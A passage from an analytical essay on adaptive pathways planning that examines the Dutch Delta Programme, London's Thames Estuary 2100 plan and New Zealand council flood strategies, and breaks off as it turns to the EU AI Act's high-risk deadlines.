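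The approach has limits, though, because some measures fail for reasons other than sea level. The Wadden Sea's tidal flats grow as currents deposit sand and mud, so whether they keep up depends on how fast the sea rises, and a new scenario with a faster rise does change the outcome for them. A consultancy report for the programme put their limit at 20 to 30 millimetres a year. The Expertise Netwerk Waterveiligheid (ENW), a group of flood-safety experts who advise the ministry, disputed this figure in *Tijdlijnen Kennisprogramma Zeespiegelstijging* (2026), because the study it knew of showed the flats falling behind at about 4 millimetres a year.

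The Maeslant barrier near Rotterdam and the Eastern Scheldt barrier in the southwest will reach the end of their working lives between 2070 and 2100, when Karremans expects the sea to have risen about 70 centimetres. He wrote that their age would determine when the government first replaces them, however much the sea rises. Once the sea has risen about 60 centimetres, though, the barriers will close more often, which hinders shipping. Until it has risen half a metre, water shortages come mainly from drought and low river flow, which the researchers could not represent by a sea level alone.

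### Too many routes for one map

The ministry also wanted pathways maps from the programme. In February 2025 the consultancy Sweco produced a report on adaptation pathways. By October another consultancy, Haskoning, had replaced the pathways with timelines that show when problems appear and when the government must decide. ENW quotes Haskoning's explanation that the number of possible end states and pathways had made the overview too complex.

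For the period after 2100, the researchers explored five directions: letting the land grow with the sea, adapting land use to the water, building out to sea, and protecting the present coast with either open or closed river mouths. If planners could choose separately for three bodies of water, they would have 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 end states, before considering the order and timing of the steps. Haasnoot and colleagues had already warned in 2013 that the real Delta Programme was harder to map than their example, because pathways in different regions affect each other. The number of pathways on an AI map covering several countries and kinds of harm would multiply in the same way.

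Haskoning's timelines were easier to read but left out some information. Their horizontal axis pairs periods such as 2025, 2070–2100 and 2100–2200 with amounts of sea-level rise, which again ties levels to dates that the researchers had carefully separated. ENW noted that the report mentions a faster rise without systematically working out alternative timelines for it. ENW also asked why Haskoning had included some measures and left out others, and found that in one figure the IJsselmeer area needs no measures after 2070–2100. There was no timeline for the Wadden area.

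ENW also thought that the report did not always justify its lead times, the time between exploring a measure and carrying it out. It added that public debate about a new strategy may take longer than implementing it. A planner who counts only construction time would then place the decision point too late. If the invented town argued for ten years about whether to broaden its dike, the council would have to open the question twenty years ahead instead of ten.

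The experts still considered the timelines a valuable way to organize the research and a good step forward. They asked for clear years in which the government must make or reconsider its choices, and for a strategy covering the first metre of sea-level rise. In 2013, Haasnoot and colleagues had instead suggested showing senior decision-makers a simplified map of the preferred routes and keeping the full map in the background. That would have given ministers something readable without removing the branches from the analysis.

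The government kept the idea of adaptive planning. In May 2026 it published a draft national adaptation strategy that sets out options for each sector up to 2100. Rijksoverheid's *Volgende stap om Nederland weerbaar te houden bij klimaatverandering* (2026) explains that the speed of climate change will determine which choices arise and when.

### The 2026 review

On 7 September 2026 the delta commissioner, Co Verdaas, gave Karremans the results of the second recalibration. Its main conclusion, according to Deltaprogramma's *Het leven in de Nederlandse delta gaat ingrijpend veranderen* (2026), was that continuing on the present course is "no option". In June the minister had told parliament that the present flood strategy would last for a long time.

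These statements conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different tipping points. The minister was writing about whether dikes and barriers can keep out the sea, which depended on money and space. Verdaas was judging the whole system, including drainage, fresh water, farming and building. Officials had drawn the same distinction in their June note. They saw no need to change the flood strategy in the coming century but expected poorer drainage and salt to require changes in water management. The parts of the current policy fail at different times, which a single verdict on it would have hidden.

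The Delta Programme 2027 kept several measures, including more dike reinforcement, with space along all large waters for later work, and the continued use of sand to maintain the coast (Deltaprogramma, 2026). By 2050 everyone behind the dikes should have a basic level of protection, and the country should be able to cope with water shortages. Verdaas also wants to widen rivers at bottlenecks and asked for land along them to be reserved soon. Reserving this land is an enabling action, like reserving the strip behind the invented town's dike.

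The commissioner advised changing the level of the IJsselmeer in steps so that the lake can supply more water, since half the country depends on it in dry periods. Water boards, the regional water authorities, would have to change their inlets, and marinas would need adjusting so that boats can still reach the jetties at low water. These changes suggest that the lake will fall further in dry summers, as in two of the measures on the 2013 list that remain possible with pumps. The programme had not yet published its detailed report on the IJsselmeer area when it released the other regional reports in September.

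By then engineers had nearly finished the pumps. Karremans opened a pumping station in the Afsluitdijk on 1 October 2026, with six pumps that can together move 275 cubic metres of water a second. Van Oord, one of the builders, said the project also included new sluices, according to PortNews' *Netherlands completes 32-km Afsluitdijk upgrade, boosts discharge capacity 45%* (2026). Water managers will still drain by gravity whenever the sea is low enough, and pump when it is not. They will need more capacity from about 2045, and the plan is to expand drainage capacity first and rely more on pumps later.

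In 2013, Haasnoot and colleagues treated raising the lake and building large pumps as alternatives. The government later found a smaller step between the two and took it while renovating the dam, the kind of opportunity the researchers had recommended using. A map drawn in advance will often lack such intermediate measures, which is a reason to redraw it regularly.

Verdaas left the largest choices open. The programme has moved decisions that the government cannot or need not make yet to a "development agenda", with research to prepare them. One concerns the mouth of the Rhine and Meuse, where the open connection with the sea could become dangerous as sea and rivers rise, and lets in salt water when the rivers are low. Replacing the Maeslant barrier could change the future of Rotterdam's port. Verdaas wants preparations to start now because the climate is changing faster than expected, while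 Karremans expects the barrier's age to determine when it is replaced. Preparation is the first step either way. If the barrier has to be replaced in 2070, the earliest year in the minister's range, planners have 44 years for research, debate and construction.

Postponing the choice is consistent with DAPP if the agenda leads to a decision in time. A pathways plan would set a year or a sea level as the decision point. In February, ENW had asked for the timelines to include such decision years. Without them, officials could postpone the choice at every six-year review and still follow the procedure correctly.

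### The money for the next step

The programme will be expensive. Spending on flood defences, fresh water and climate-proofing is about 1% of Dutch national income, or just over €11 billion a year, and Verdaas said it must rise to at least 2% (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns*). The new pumps at IJmuiden alone would cost an estimated €1.4 to €2.3 billion (IamExpat, *22bn euros is bare minimum for Dutch flood safety, report warns*).

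The Delta Fund was already short of money, as a member of parliament had pointed out earlier in the year when a committee of the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house, discussed the coming recalibration. In November the province of Zuid-Holland estimated that the fund's measures would cost about €40 billion up to 2050, of which the state had made €28 billion available. The province warned in Omroep Archipel's *Provincie vraagt Rijk om oplossing voor tekort van 12 miljard euro* that dike reinforcement could fall behind schedule without the missing €12 billion. The province wants more money from the state, so its estimate is probably not too low, but the gap would matter even if the province had overstated it by half.

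On 16 October, five weeks after the commissioner's appeal, Karremans set out his priorities for the transport and water funds in a letter to parliament. The letter, posted on 1848.nl as *Prioritering en perspectief Mobiliteits- en Deltafonds* (2026), begins with the bridges, locks and flood defences of the 1950s to 1970s, which now need renewal. The cabinet set aside €18 billion for maintaining infrastructure of all kinds. To pay for this, it postponed new projects, including a wider lock for larger ships at Kornwerderzand, in the Afsluitdijk. Nieuws.nl's *Karremans bezweert gepauzeerde projecten later weer te hervatten* reports his promise that the government would resume the postponed projects.

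He also cut spending on water quality and drought. Many of these projects were regional, he said, and the water boards would now have to take responsibility for them. The cuts followed a summer of severe drought in which, according to Deltaprogramma, earlier freshwater measures had prevented much greater problems. Haasnoot and colleagues had expected a dry year to make such measures easier to approve. Public support may well have grown, but a month later other repairs took priority for funding. One case doesn't refute their expectation, and the cabinet may change its mind, but planners should not count on a crisis to bring funding for the next branch.

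Poor maintenance can also make a measure fail long before the date on the map. In 2026, Rijkswaterstaat, the agency that runs the national flood defences, rated the condition of the storm surge barriers as mediocre for the first time. Its senior flood-safety adviser, Harold van Waveren, said in EenVandaag's *Onderhoud stormvloedkeringen loopt achter en dat leidt tot zorgen* that two of the six barriers had failed to meet their legal requirements in 2025. The agency had fallen behind on maintenance, and the Maeslant barrier's control software needed replacing.

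The law allows the Maeslant barrier one failure per hundred closures. A barrier that falls short of its standard has reached its tipping point in the planning sense, whatever the sea level. Van Waveren said that technicians had made many improvements since and that the country was still safe. But the Knowledge Programme's estimates, up to 3 metres of sea-level rise, assume that barriers close when they should. Failure rates and overdue maintenance should therefore be among the signposts, and engineers can measure them much sooner than they can detect a trend in sea level.

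## London's tidal defences: the Thames Estuary 2100 plan and its first revision

The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river in east London, needs regular maintenance to close reliably, as the Dutch barriers do. To allow for this maintenance, the Environment Agency, the public body that runs the barrier, says it should close no more than 50 times a year on average. The Agency used that limit to work out some of the dates in Thames Estuary 2100, its plan for protecting London from the sea until the end of the century. It published the plan in 2012, a year before the founding paper on DAPP, and completed the first full revision in 2023.

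### The 2012 plan

In 2012, 1.25 million people lived on land that a high tide could flood, behind 330 kilometres of walls and embankments. The Environment Agency's *TE2100 Plan* (2012) divided this land into 23 areas and set a policy for each. The policy for central London was to reduce the yearly chance of a tidal flood from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand. In some marshes near the sea, it was to keep the walls at their current height and accept more frequent floods.

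Engineers had found that the existing defences had more spare capacity than people had thought. With repairs and higher walls, they could serve until 2070. For the period after that, the Agency kept four options:

- improve the existing defences, including the Thames Barrier;
- let storm tides spill into four areas of marsh, which would lower the water level at the barrier;
- build a new barrier further downstream, at Long Reach or Tilbury;
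- build a barrier with locks, so that ships can pass while the gates are closed.

The Agency had also considered a barrage that would shut out the tide permanently. It dropped this idea after research with the Met Office lowered the worst-case rise in extreme water levels this century from 4.2 metres to 2.7 metres.

The two leading options were improving the existing defences and building a new barrier at Long Reach. The new barrier scored slightly better on costs and benefits, while improving the existing defences was better for the environment. Both options required the same work until 2070, so the Agency postponed the choice until about 2050, which left 20 years to design and build. It rejected a single large investment at the start because that would be expensive, harm the environment and perhaps leave London with a "white elephant" if the sea rose slowly.

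The work fell into three phases, with costs that exclude inflation:

| Phase | Main work | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2034 | Maintain the defences, plan with councils and reserve land | £1.5 billion |
| 2035–2049 | Raise, repair and replace walls and smaller barriers | £1.8 billion |
| From 2050 | Choose and build the end-of-century option | £6–7 billion |

The planners chose ten indicators to monitor. Five concern the water and the defences: mean sea level, the height of storm surges, peak river flows, the condition of the walls, and the closures and reliability of the barriers. The others are building on the floodplain, erosion, tidal habitat, planning decisions and public attitudes to flooding. The Agency would check the indicators every five years and revise the plan at least every ten, or sooner if an indicator changed significantly.

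These indicators are signposts. The plan also calls them "triggers for change", but its list gives no trigger values, so officials have to judge what counts as a significant change. The prepared responses are clearer. Officials can move the date of a measure, switch to another option, or adapt a structure designed with later changes in mind. For example, builders can give a replacement wall foundations strong enough for a higher one.

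### Why the number of closures matters

Upstream of the barrier, the river walls keep out ordinary high tides, and the barrier keeps out storm tides. Staff close the gates when they expect the water to overtop the upstream walls. In simplified form, they close them when

$$F + e > W,$$

where $F$ is the forecast water level, $e$ is an allowance for forecasting error and $W$ is the height of the walls. As the sea rises, $F$ exceeds this limit more often, at first in storms and later on ordinary spring tides, the highest of the regular tides.

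The Thames has about 700 high tides a year, so 50 closures a year would shut out roughly 7% of them. Each closure delays ships and takes time away from maintenance, and heavy use makes the barrier more expensive to keep reliable. Without proper maintenance, the gates may fail to close when a storm threatens London.

Higher upstream walls raise $W$, so staff can let higher tides pass up the river. Suppose, using invented figures, that the walls are 5 metres high, the allowance is 0.3 metres and the sea rises by 1 centimetre a year. Staff would close the gates for any forecast above 4.7 metres. Raising the walls by 50 centimetres would offset 50 years of sea-level rise, and cutting the allowance by 10 centimetres would offset another 10 years.

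The Agency sometimes closes the barrier to keep out the tide and make room for river water in west London, and it can also avoid some of these closures. In the winter of 2013–2014, when rainfall broke records, the barrier closed 50 times. Under the Environment Agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary (outcomes)*, staff will stop using the barrier for smaller river floods by 2035, once west London has other protection.

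The barrier's height sets another tipping point. From about 2070 the barrier will no longer give the required protection against storm tides, according to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*. Higher upstream walls reduce wear on the gates but do not remove the height limit.

### What moved the dates

The first check of the indicators changed no dates. The Environment Agency's 2016 summary, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), reported that sea level had risen by about 4.5 millimetres a year between 1999 and 2014, slightly faster than the plan assumed. Officials thought a much faster rise unlikely, though their method did not account for future climate change. They found no trend in storm surges, river flows or closures, but they had no data on waves, no accurate measurement of tidal habitat and no results for planning decisions.

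The full revision followed in April 2023. The table combines the original dates with those in the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* and its later guidance.

| Step | 2012 plan | Revised plan | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise downstream walls | 2040 | 2040 | no change |
| Choose the end-of-century option | 2050 | 2040 | more time for planning and approval |
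| Raise upstream walls | 2065 | 2050 | higher sea-level projection and higher starting level for spring tides |
| Have the chosen option working | 2070 | 2070 | no change |
| Raise upstream walls again | 2100 | 2090 | no separate reason |
| Have a barrier with locks working | after 2135 | 2120 | no separate reason |

Sources differ on why the upstream date was brought forward. In *Tackling flood risk*, Climate London attributed the change to more frequent use of the barrier and said that the sea was rising as fast as the plan had anticipated. In its May 2023 press release, *Thames Estuary 2100*, the Environment Agency blamed "accelerating sea level rises" and cited better climate models.

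The Environment Agency's ten-year monitoring review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (February 2021), found no statistically significant increase in closures. Officials expected more closures in future, and Climate London seems to have mistaken this expectation for an observed trend. The sea was rising faster, by 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018, compared with an average of 1.4 since 1911. But this rate was close to the original projections, which had already allowed for acceleration.

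Two changes in the calculation produced an earlier date. Officials adopted the highest scenario in the Met Office's 2018 projections, a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100, whereas the original plan assumed 90 centimetres by 2100. They also corrected the present-day level of spring tides, from which they measure future rise, and the corrected level was higher. The Agency has not said how many of the 15 years are due to each change.

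Tide gauges cannot yet show whether the higher projection is right, because the recent rate of sea level rise fits both the old and new projections. The sea rose about 10 centimetres between 1990 and 2018, or 3.6 millimetres a year. To reach 1.15 metres by 2100, it would have to rise by an average of almost 13 millimetres a year after 2018, more than three times as fast. The Agency chose the highest scenario because a flood in London could do extreme damage. Like the invented town that set its trigger for the fastest plausible rise, it accepted that it might build earlier than necessary.

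Downstream, the higher projection pointed to an earlier date, but the correction lowered the starting level for storm tides. Officials thought in 2021 that the tipping point might even move later, but they kept it at 2040. They raised their estimate of the planning time for these walls from 5 years to between 10 and 15, which moved the latest start for planning from 2035 to between 2025 and 2030.

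The end-of-century decision moved from 2050 to 2040 for a similar reason. The chosen option is due in 2070, so the earlier date leaves 30 years instead of 20. Measurements of the sea could not have revealed this problem, because it concerned how long it takes to plan and approve a barrier, and none of the ten indicators measures lead time.

In 2023, as in 2012, the Agency kept all the options open, but it no longer had two front runners. Its economic review found four options with very similar costs and benefits: improving the present barrier, with or without flood storage, or building a new one at either of the two downstream sites. The Agency considers locks too expensive for now, but expects to need them by 2120 whichever option it chooses, because raising the upstream walls a third time would change the riverside too much.

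### Pathways planning or ordinary replanning

Much of the revision was ordinary replanning. Officials reopened the plan because ten years had passed; no indicator had crossed a preset value and triggered action. They used new national projections that any competent flood authority would have had to consider, and they did not switch pathways. The new dates came out in 2023, five years after the projections, but that delay matters little when the deadline is 2050.

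But the structure of the 2012 plan made the revision simpler. The Agency had fixed the required wall heights and let the dates depend on the projections, so it could move a deadline by 15 years without redesigning the scheme. It had also not committed to a site. Choosing Long Reach in 2012 would have ruled out alternatives that now look about as good, although for the same reason it might not have been a serious mistake.

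Suppose the Agency had instead kept the 2012 dates whatever happened. Under current projections, closures would pass the limit around 2050, and for the next 15 years engineers would have to choose between closing the gates too often and letting more water reach the walls. If the government chose a new barrier in 2050 and needed 30 years to prepare and build it, it would be ready in 2080, ten years late.

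This comparison makes the adaptive plan look better than the evidence supports. None of these dates has arrived, so nobody has yet benefited from moving them. If the sea rises more slowly than in the highest scenario, Londoners will have paid for higher walls earlier than necessary. A government with a fixed schedule would probably also have changed it after reading the new projections. There is no rival plan for the estuary to compare, so the advantage of the 2012 approach over a conventional plan with regular reviews is a matter of judgement. The advantage is probably that planners know beforehand which dates depend on which numbers.

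### Who pays

The Environment Agency expects to spend about £16.2 billion between 2023 and 2100, according to its *Funding Thames Estuary 2100*. Its estimate has risen by around 50% since 2012 because of inflation, walls deteriorating faster than expected, and a better understanding of the defences. The indicator for wall condition had shown this deterioration, with the share of walls in the required condition falling from 98.6% to 97.5% in five years, just below the 98% target.

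The main government grant for flood defence will not cover the whole cost, and to receive it the Agency must obtain contributions from people who benefit from the defences, such as businesses, landowners and infrastructure companies. For comparison, the Environment Agency's *Better flood protection target exceeded* reported in April 2026 that the government plans to invest at least £10.5 billion in flood defences across England up to 2036.

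The Agency maintains only 12% of the estuary's walls and embankments by number, or 39% by length. Most of the others are upstream of the barrier, where the revision brought the deadline forward by 15 years, so many owners who do not control the plan face bills sooner. Under an Act of 1879, the Agency can repair neglected walls in London and recover the cost from their owners. Outside London, it has no express power to make owners maintain their defences. In 2023 it promised an investment strategy by 2025, including a proposal for funding a replacement barrier.

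### Developments since 2023

In December 2025 the Agency published maps of two areas where it might build a new barrier, 4 square kilometres at Long Reach and 7 at Gravesend Reach, near Tilbury. It needs to secure the land by 2050. Until it chooses an option, it needs rights to land for all of them, and demand for land in the estuary is very high. Reserving land is an enabling action, but the cost grows with the number of options.

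The Agency planned its next check of the indicators for 2025. The IET's *Thames Barrier may need 20bn replacement decades earlier than predicted* cites an August 2026 Financial Times report that London might have to replace the barrier up to two decades early, at a cost of at least £20 billion. That cost is more than the Agency's 2023 estimate for the whole programme to 2100.

72news.ru's *Лондон решил досрочно возвести новую дамбу от наводнений*, a Russian summary of the newspaper's report, cites unnamed officials who said that heavy use had worn the barrier and hindered repairs, so it might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. They expected 50 closures a year by 2035, which would bring the barrier to its limit 15 years before the deadline for higher upstream walls.

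This evidence is second-hand, and the closure figures should be treated with caution. The barrier was approaching its 200th closure in early 2021 and had passed 220 by August 2026, which suggests about five closures a year. An average of 50 closures a year by 2035 would be a tenfold increase in nine years. The earlier replacement dates are not new, though. In e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*, an outside expert was fairly confident that the barrier could last until 2050 or 2060, but only if the Agency stopped closing it for river floods, improved its forecasts and at some point raised the walls.

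If the Agency needs a replacement by 2060 and still allows 30 years for it, it must choose by 2030. It plans to review and narrow down the options by then, but not to decide until 2040. If it needs a replacement by 2050, it should have decided by 2020, so it would have to build faster or keep the present barrier going by raising the upstream walls and reducing closures sooner than planned.

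## New Zealand councils: getting the method used and paying for the next step

Dutch and English flood planners can draw on national funds, even if these fall short. New Zealand's regional, city and district councils plan their own flood and coastal defences and raise much of the money from rates, the local property tax. Each council adopts a ten-year spending plan and renews it every three years. A century-long pathway therefore depends on more than thirty renewals, and the councillors who approve it cannot commit their successors to paying for its later steps.

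### A game for flood managers

In 2011 Greater Wellington Regional Council was preparing to complete Hutt City's flood defences along the Hutt River. It had promised residents protection against a flood that occurs once in 440 years on average, and it wanted to keep that standard for at least a century. The law also required it to consider the effects of climate change. Earlier engineers had designed such defences as if the future climate would resemble the past.

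Council staff asked researchers at Victoria University of Wellington for help. They first gave presentations on changing flood risk, then introduced the Sustainable Delta Game, a simulation from the Netherlands. Two teams draw up a water management plan for the next 100 years and carry it out, according to the International Water Association. Players may change their views of the river over time and then have to negotiate again. Maastricht University's *Adaptation Pathways* reports that players experienced different kinds of uncertainty and learned what these mean for decisions.

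The flood staff then organised more workshops themselves, and elected councillors attended several sessions. The council helped pay for a New Zealand version of the game, and the university and Deltares, a Dutch research institute, trained the staff. The flood group used DAPP for the Hutt River and later for other rivers.

The council adopted the method after its staff had played the game, but the game's effect can't be separated from other influences. New international climate reports and recent floods had already raised concern, senior managers supported the work, and staff trusted the university's facilitator. The council might have adopted the method even if its staff had only heard the presentations.

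The method soon spread beyond Wellington. In December 2017 the national environment ministry published coastal hazard guidance for all councils, with DAPP as its framework. Two of the researchers who helped write it, Judy Lawrence and Rob Bell, were on a team introducing DAPP to councils in Hawke's Bay at the time. The ministry updated the guidance in 2024.

### Pricing the routes on the Hutt

The options for the Hutt differed mainly in how much water the channel could carry. Option 5A, one of the cheaper ones, would carry 2,300 cubic metres a second. The river now exceeds that flow about once in 440 years, but by 2100 it would do so once in 24 years in a high-emissions scenario with about 3.4°C of warming. Option 2C would carry 2,800 cubic metres a second, which the river now exceeds once in 2,800 years and would exceed once in 225 years by 2100 in the same scenario. Even 2C would therefore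 reach its tipping point before the end of the century.

In May 2015 a council subcommittee narrowed the list to options 4, 2C and 1A. Option 4 offered the same flood protection as 5A. Option 1A offered the same protection as 2C but cost much more. PS Consulting's *Flood Protection* (2015) priced the routes between the three options using real options analysis, which puts a value on being able to decide later. The totals below combine construction costs and expected flood damage over a century, in millions of New Zealand dollars, with future amounts discounted at 3% a year.

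| Route | Total if the climate stays the same | Total in the high-emissions scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Option 4, never upgraded | 126 | 202 |
| Option 4 now, upgraded to 2C from 2045 if necessary | 126 | 183 |
| Option 2C now | 136 | 154 |
| Option 1A now | 252 | 270 |

Nobody could say how likely the high-emissions scenario was, so the consultants calculated how likely it would have to be for building 2C at once to be the cheaper choice. They put this cut-off at 48% and concluded that most of their tests favoured starting with option 4.

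The 48% is too high. The consultants averaged the cost of starting with option 4 over both climates, but compared it with the cost of 2C in the high-emissions scenario alone. With $p$ as the probability of that scenario, they solved

$$126.4(1-p) + 182.9p = 153.7.$$

If the climate stays the same, however, 2C costs only 136 million, so the right-hand side should vary with $p$ as well:

$$126.4(1-p) + 182.9p = 136.0(1-p) + 153.7p.$$

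Starting with option 4 saves roughly 10 million if the climate stays the same and costs roughly 29 million more if it follows the high-emissions scenario. If these are the only two possibilities, the expected costs are equal when the high-emissions scenario has a probability of about 25%, so starting with option 4 is the better choice only if an unchanged climate is at least three times as likely.

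The correction does not affect the advice to postpone option 1A. Moving from option 4 to 1A in 2045 would cost 237 million in the high-emissions scenario, less than building 1A immediately. Starting with option 4 also looks better if warming stops at 2°C, because flood losses then rise less. PS Consulting warned that if the cost estimates for options 4 and 2C were each wrong by 15%, in opposite directions, the cut-off could be close to zero, and it advised the council to refine both estimates first.

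The council left out 1A as too expensive for the time being and asked residents to choose between options 4 and 2C. They overwhelmingly preferred 2C, and the council adopted it. Owners whose land the council needed wanted it to buy right away. Under option 4 they might have waited ten years, by which time a later council could have had other priorities.

With a cut-off of 25%, it is no longer clear that the residents paid extra for certainty, as they did on the consultants' figures. The 183 million in the table also assumes that a future council funds the upgrade in 2045. If it doesn't, the total rises to 202 million and the cut-off falls to 16%. The case for building more at the start therefore gets stronger as people become less confident that the next step will happen.

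The council did not fully develop its triggers. It intended to define the signals by how much flooding and disruption residents would tolerate, and to review the scheme every ten years regardless. In *A novel illustration of real options analysis*, Stroombergen and Lawrence (2022) reviewed their own applications of the technique to a flood plan and a coastal strategy. They concluded that it suits such decisions and works alongside DAPP, including for managed retreat, the planned relocation of homes away from a hazard. The technique puts a price on waiting, but the funding that makes waiting safe has to be secured separately.

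### Hawke's Bay: routes in a year, funding still open

Further up the east coast, the sea is eroding the shore of Hawke's Bay. Nearly 8,000 homes in Napier stand less than 1.5 metres above the spring high tide mark. In late 2014 Napier City Council, Hastings District Council and the Hawke's Bay Regional Council, which covers both areas, began to prepare a joint plan for the coast between Clifton and Tangoio up to 2120. Councillors from all three sat on a committee with representatives of three Māori trusts.

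Consultants assessed erosion and flooding for 16 stretches of coast. Two panels, one for the north and one for the south, then considered how to respond. Their members came from local communities, Māori groups, business and government, and the panels' areas deliberately crossed council boundaries. Starting in January 2017, the panels held eleven workshops, in which they scored the options on several criteria and used real options analysis. For each priority stretch they recommended a short-term, a medium-term and a long-term response. The joint committee endorsed the recommendations in February 2018, and the three councils accepted them as the basis for the next phase.

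The long horizon made residents more willing to discuss managed retreat. Officials interviewed for the Ministry for the Environment's *Challenges with implementing the Clifton to Tangoio Coastal Hazards Strategy 2120* (2020) said that residents had previously found it too difficult to talk about, but could consider it as a later step on a route that began with other measures.

The triggers were harder to settle. The ministry's explanation of DAPP gives half a metre of flooding on a spring high tide as an example of a trigger. At that point, decision-makers know the present measure is insufficient and must choose between, say, a higher sea wall and retreat. In the terms used for the invented town, that is closer to a tipping point than a trigger, because it leaves no lead time to build the wall or move the houses.

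In 2020 officials in Hawke's Bay were still working out how to choose triggers with residents and how to write them into council plans. They also had to decide whether reaching a trigger would start a new application for legal consent or activate a measure that already had consent. A new application would add to the lead time, so the trigger would have to come earlier.

A consultancy's rough estimate in 2016 put the cost at $130–285 million over the century, or an average of $1.3–2.9 million a year. In May 2019 the joint committee agreed in principle to start saving. Each property would pay $15 a year to the Regional Council and $15 to its city or district council, and owners directly behind a new defence would later pay more. The plan stalled over which council should collect the money. The Regional Council seemed the simplest choice, but its rates are lower than the other councils', so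 even $15 would have raised them by almost 10%. Most councillors had campaigned on small rate increases or none.

The councils also disagreed about who was in charge. The law gives both levels of council duties for natural hazards, and its drafters had expected them to agree on a sensible division. The Regional Council already ran the flood schemes on the plains, and its powers extend below the high-tide line. City and district councils are closer to residents and own many of the roads and pipes that the defences would protect. Officials pointed out that nobody argued about who paid for river flood schemes, where the Regional Council clearly leads.

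The councils spent the following years deciding who would lead. Hawke's Bay Regional Council announced that an adviser named Asher, after reviewing the law and talking to staff and councillors, had recommended that it take charge of everything from rates collection to maintenance. The council agreed in principle. In August 2024 the joint committee handed over the proposed strategy, almost ten years after work on it began.

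By then prices had risen and the region was paying for repairs after Cyclone Gabrielle. Hawke's Bay Regional Council decided it needed to ask people again which measures they wanted and could afford. In *Community asked how coastal hazard risks should be funded*, published on 2 March 2026, it invited residents to say who should pay and how. Just over 200 people replied. According to its *Coastal Hazards*, the council aims to include the strategy in its 2027 long-term plan, which will need its own public consultation.

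The panels had chosen routes in about a year, but more than eight years later no council had committed money to the later steps. Work on the coast continued. The Clifton to Tangoio Coastal Hazards Strategy's *What happens next* lists rock walls, new sand and gravel for the beach at Westshore, and repairs to beach crests after storms. But these are responses to urgent damage, and a resident complained to Hawke's Bay Today that no governing body was responsible for protecting the villages of Te Awanga and Haumoana from erosion and flooding.

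Amberley Beach, a village of 109 properties on the South Island, shows that a council can move faster. Hurunui District Council began planning with residents in 2020 and adopted a plan in June 2023. The Otago Daily Times' *Council boss rejects claims climate advice was ignored* reports that the council has since built a $750,000 embankment, funded by a special rate. The council also funded an enabling action by buying a farm for $3.8 million, where it plans to offer owners sections for $11,000 each if they choose to move. The village is small and one council ran the whole process, so Hawke's Bay could not simply have copied it.

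Some residents and neighbours of the farm oppose the project, and two candidates in the 2026 election attacked the council's climate modelling. In June the climate change minister had advised all councils against using high-end emissions scenarios. Dropping those scenarios would not change a plan's tipping points, but it would delay any trigger set for the fastest plausible rise, so a council would start later and have less time if the sea rose quickly.

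### How many plans get built

Researchers have published far more pathways studies than councils have carried out. The widest review so far, *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues, 2024), started from 1,442 papers that cite one of three founding works, narrowed them to 355 that use the words "pathway" and "adapt", and analysed 238 in depth. It concluded that the approach is "moving from theory to practice" and named long-term planning and funding among the remaining obstacles.

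The 238 are papers, and some of them only develop the method or review other work, so the count doesn't show how many plans anyone has carried out. Plans that councils quietly dropped are also less likely to appear in journals. The reviewers include two of the method's main developers, who drew on their own experience as well as the papers. They cite a survey of 13 Australian projects in which many councils had adopted pathways in their decision-making, but a council can adopt a map without funding its later steps, as in Hawke's Bay. *Dynamic adaptive pathways planning for adaptation* (2025), which reviews ten years of the method in New Zealand, also starts from the gap between knowing about climate impacts and acting before they arrive.

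### Objections from practice

One objection is that the parties to a plan want different things, so a route that works for one fails another. New Zealand's coastal policy prioritises natural features such as beaches and dunes, while residents may want a sea wall for the next few decades. On the Hutt River, the council wanted better transport links and a more attractive city centre as well as flood protection, according to Greater Wellington Regional Council's *Hutt River City Centre Section Upgrade Project Options Evaluation Report*.

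Developers of DAPP can fairly reply that their method brings such conflicts into the open. Planners can draw a map for each party, as researchers did for the three outlooks on the Waas, and look for first steps that all of them accept. But separate maps do not settle who has the final say. At a hearing in November 2026, Otaraua, a Māori kinship group in the town of Waitara, asked New Plymouth District Council not to approve any reviewed pathway without the group's early and properly funded participation. The group supported the council's draft climate plan but objected that the plan referred to partnership without defining it, as Te Ao Māori News' *Hapū sees lead role in Waitara climate plan* (2026) reports.

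The Hawke's Bay panels agreed on routes, but conflict arose over who would pay for them. A scorecard with a single cost column hides this kind of disagreement, because a route can be cheap for the region and ruinous for the 50 households that have to pay for it. Planners could add a cost column for each group of payers before anyone chooses a route. In Hawke's Bay, the panels would then have had to discuss in 2017 who should pay, a question the councils were still asking residents in 2026.

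Critics also doubt that officials will keep monitoring for decades. London's first five-year check already lacked data on several indicators. In Hawke's Bay, the Regional Council still surveys the beaches regularly, but the region has had no set value at which the surveys oblige someone to act, and no body with the money to do so. AI policy could have the same problem if a regulator tracked test results for years but no agency had the staff or legal power to respond to a bad one.

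The most serious criticism is that the word "adaptive" gives officials a respectable reason to put off an expensive decision. The Hawke's Bay case seems to support this criticism. Hawke's Bay Today cites a 2022 estimate that the region could lose 100 properties to erosion within 20 years, and five of those years will have passed when the 2027 plan takes effect. Defenders of the method can answer that the councils were arguing about rates and legal duties, which would have delayed a conventional sea wall too. The Hutt council used the same method, chose the larger scheme and began to buy land.

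The defenders are probably right about the cause. But the strategy, like the Dutch development agenda, lacked decision points, so residents of Haumoana could not point to a missed deadline.

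## The EU AI Act's high-risk rules: fixed dates against conditions

The European Union's AI Act has published deadlines, which Haumoana's residents did not have. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. Its main rules for "high-risk" systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days before that date moved the start to December 2027.

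### A chain with late steps

High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first is stand-alone systems for sensitive uses, which according to the National Law Review include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A program that ranks job applicants is one example. The second is AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, and its rules were due a year later, on 2 August 2027. Frontier models come under separate rules for general-purpose AI, which already applied.

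The duties fall mainly on providers, the companies that put the systems on the market. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a commentary by the law firm Kennedys, lists the duties by article. Providers must manage risks, check their data, write technical documentation, keep records, give users the information they need, allow for human oversight, and make the system accurate, robust and secure.

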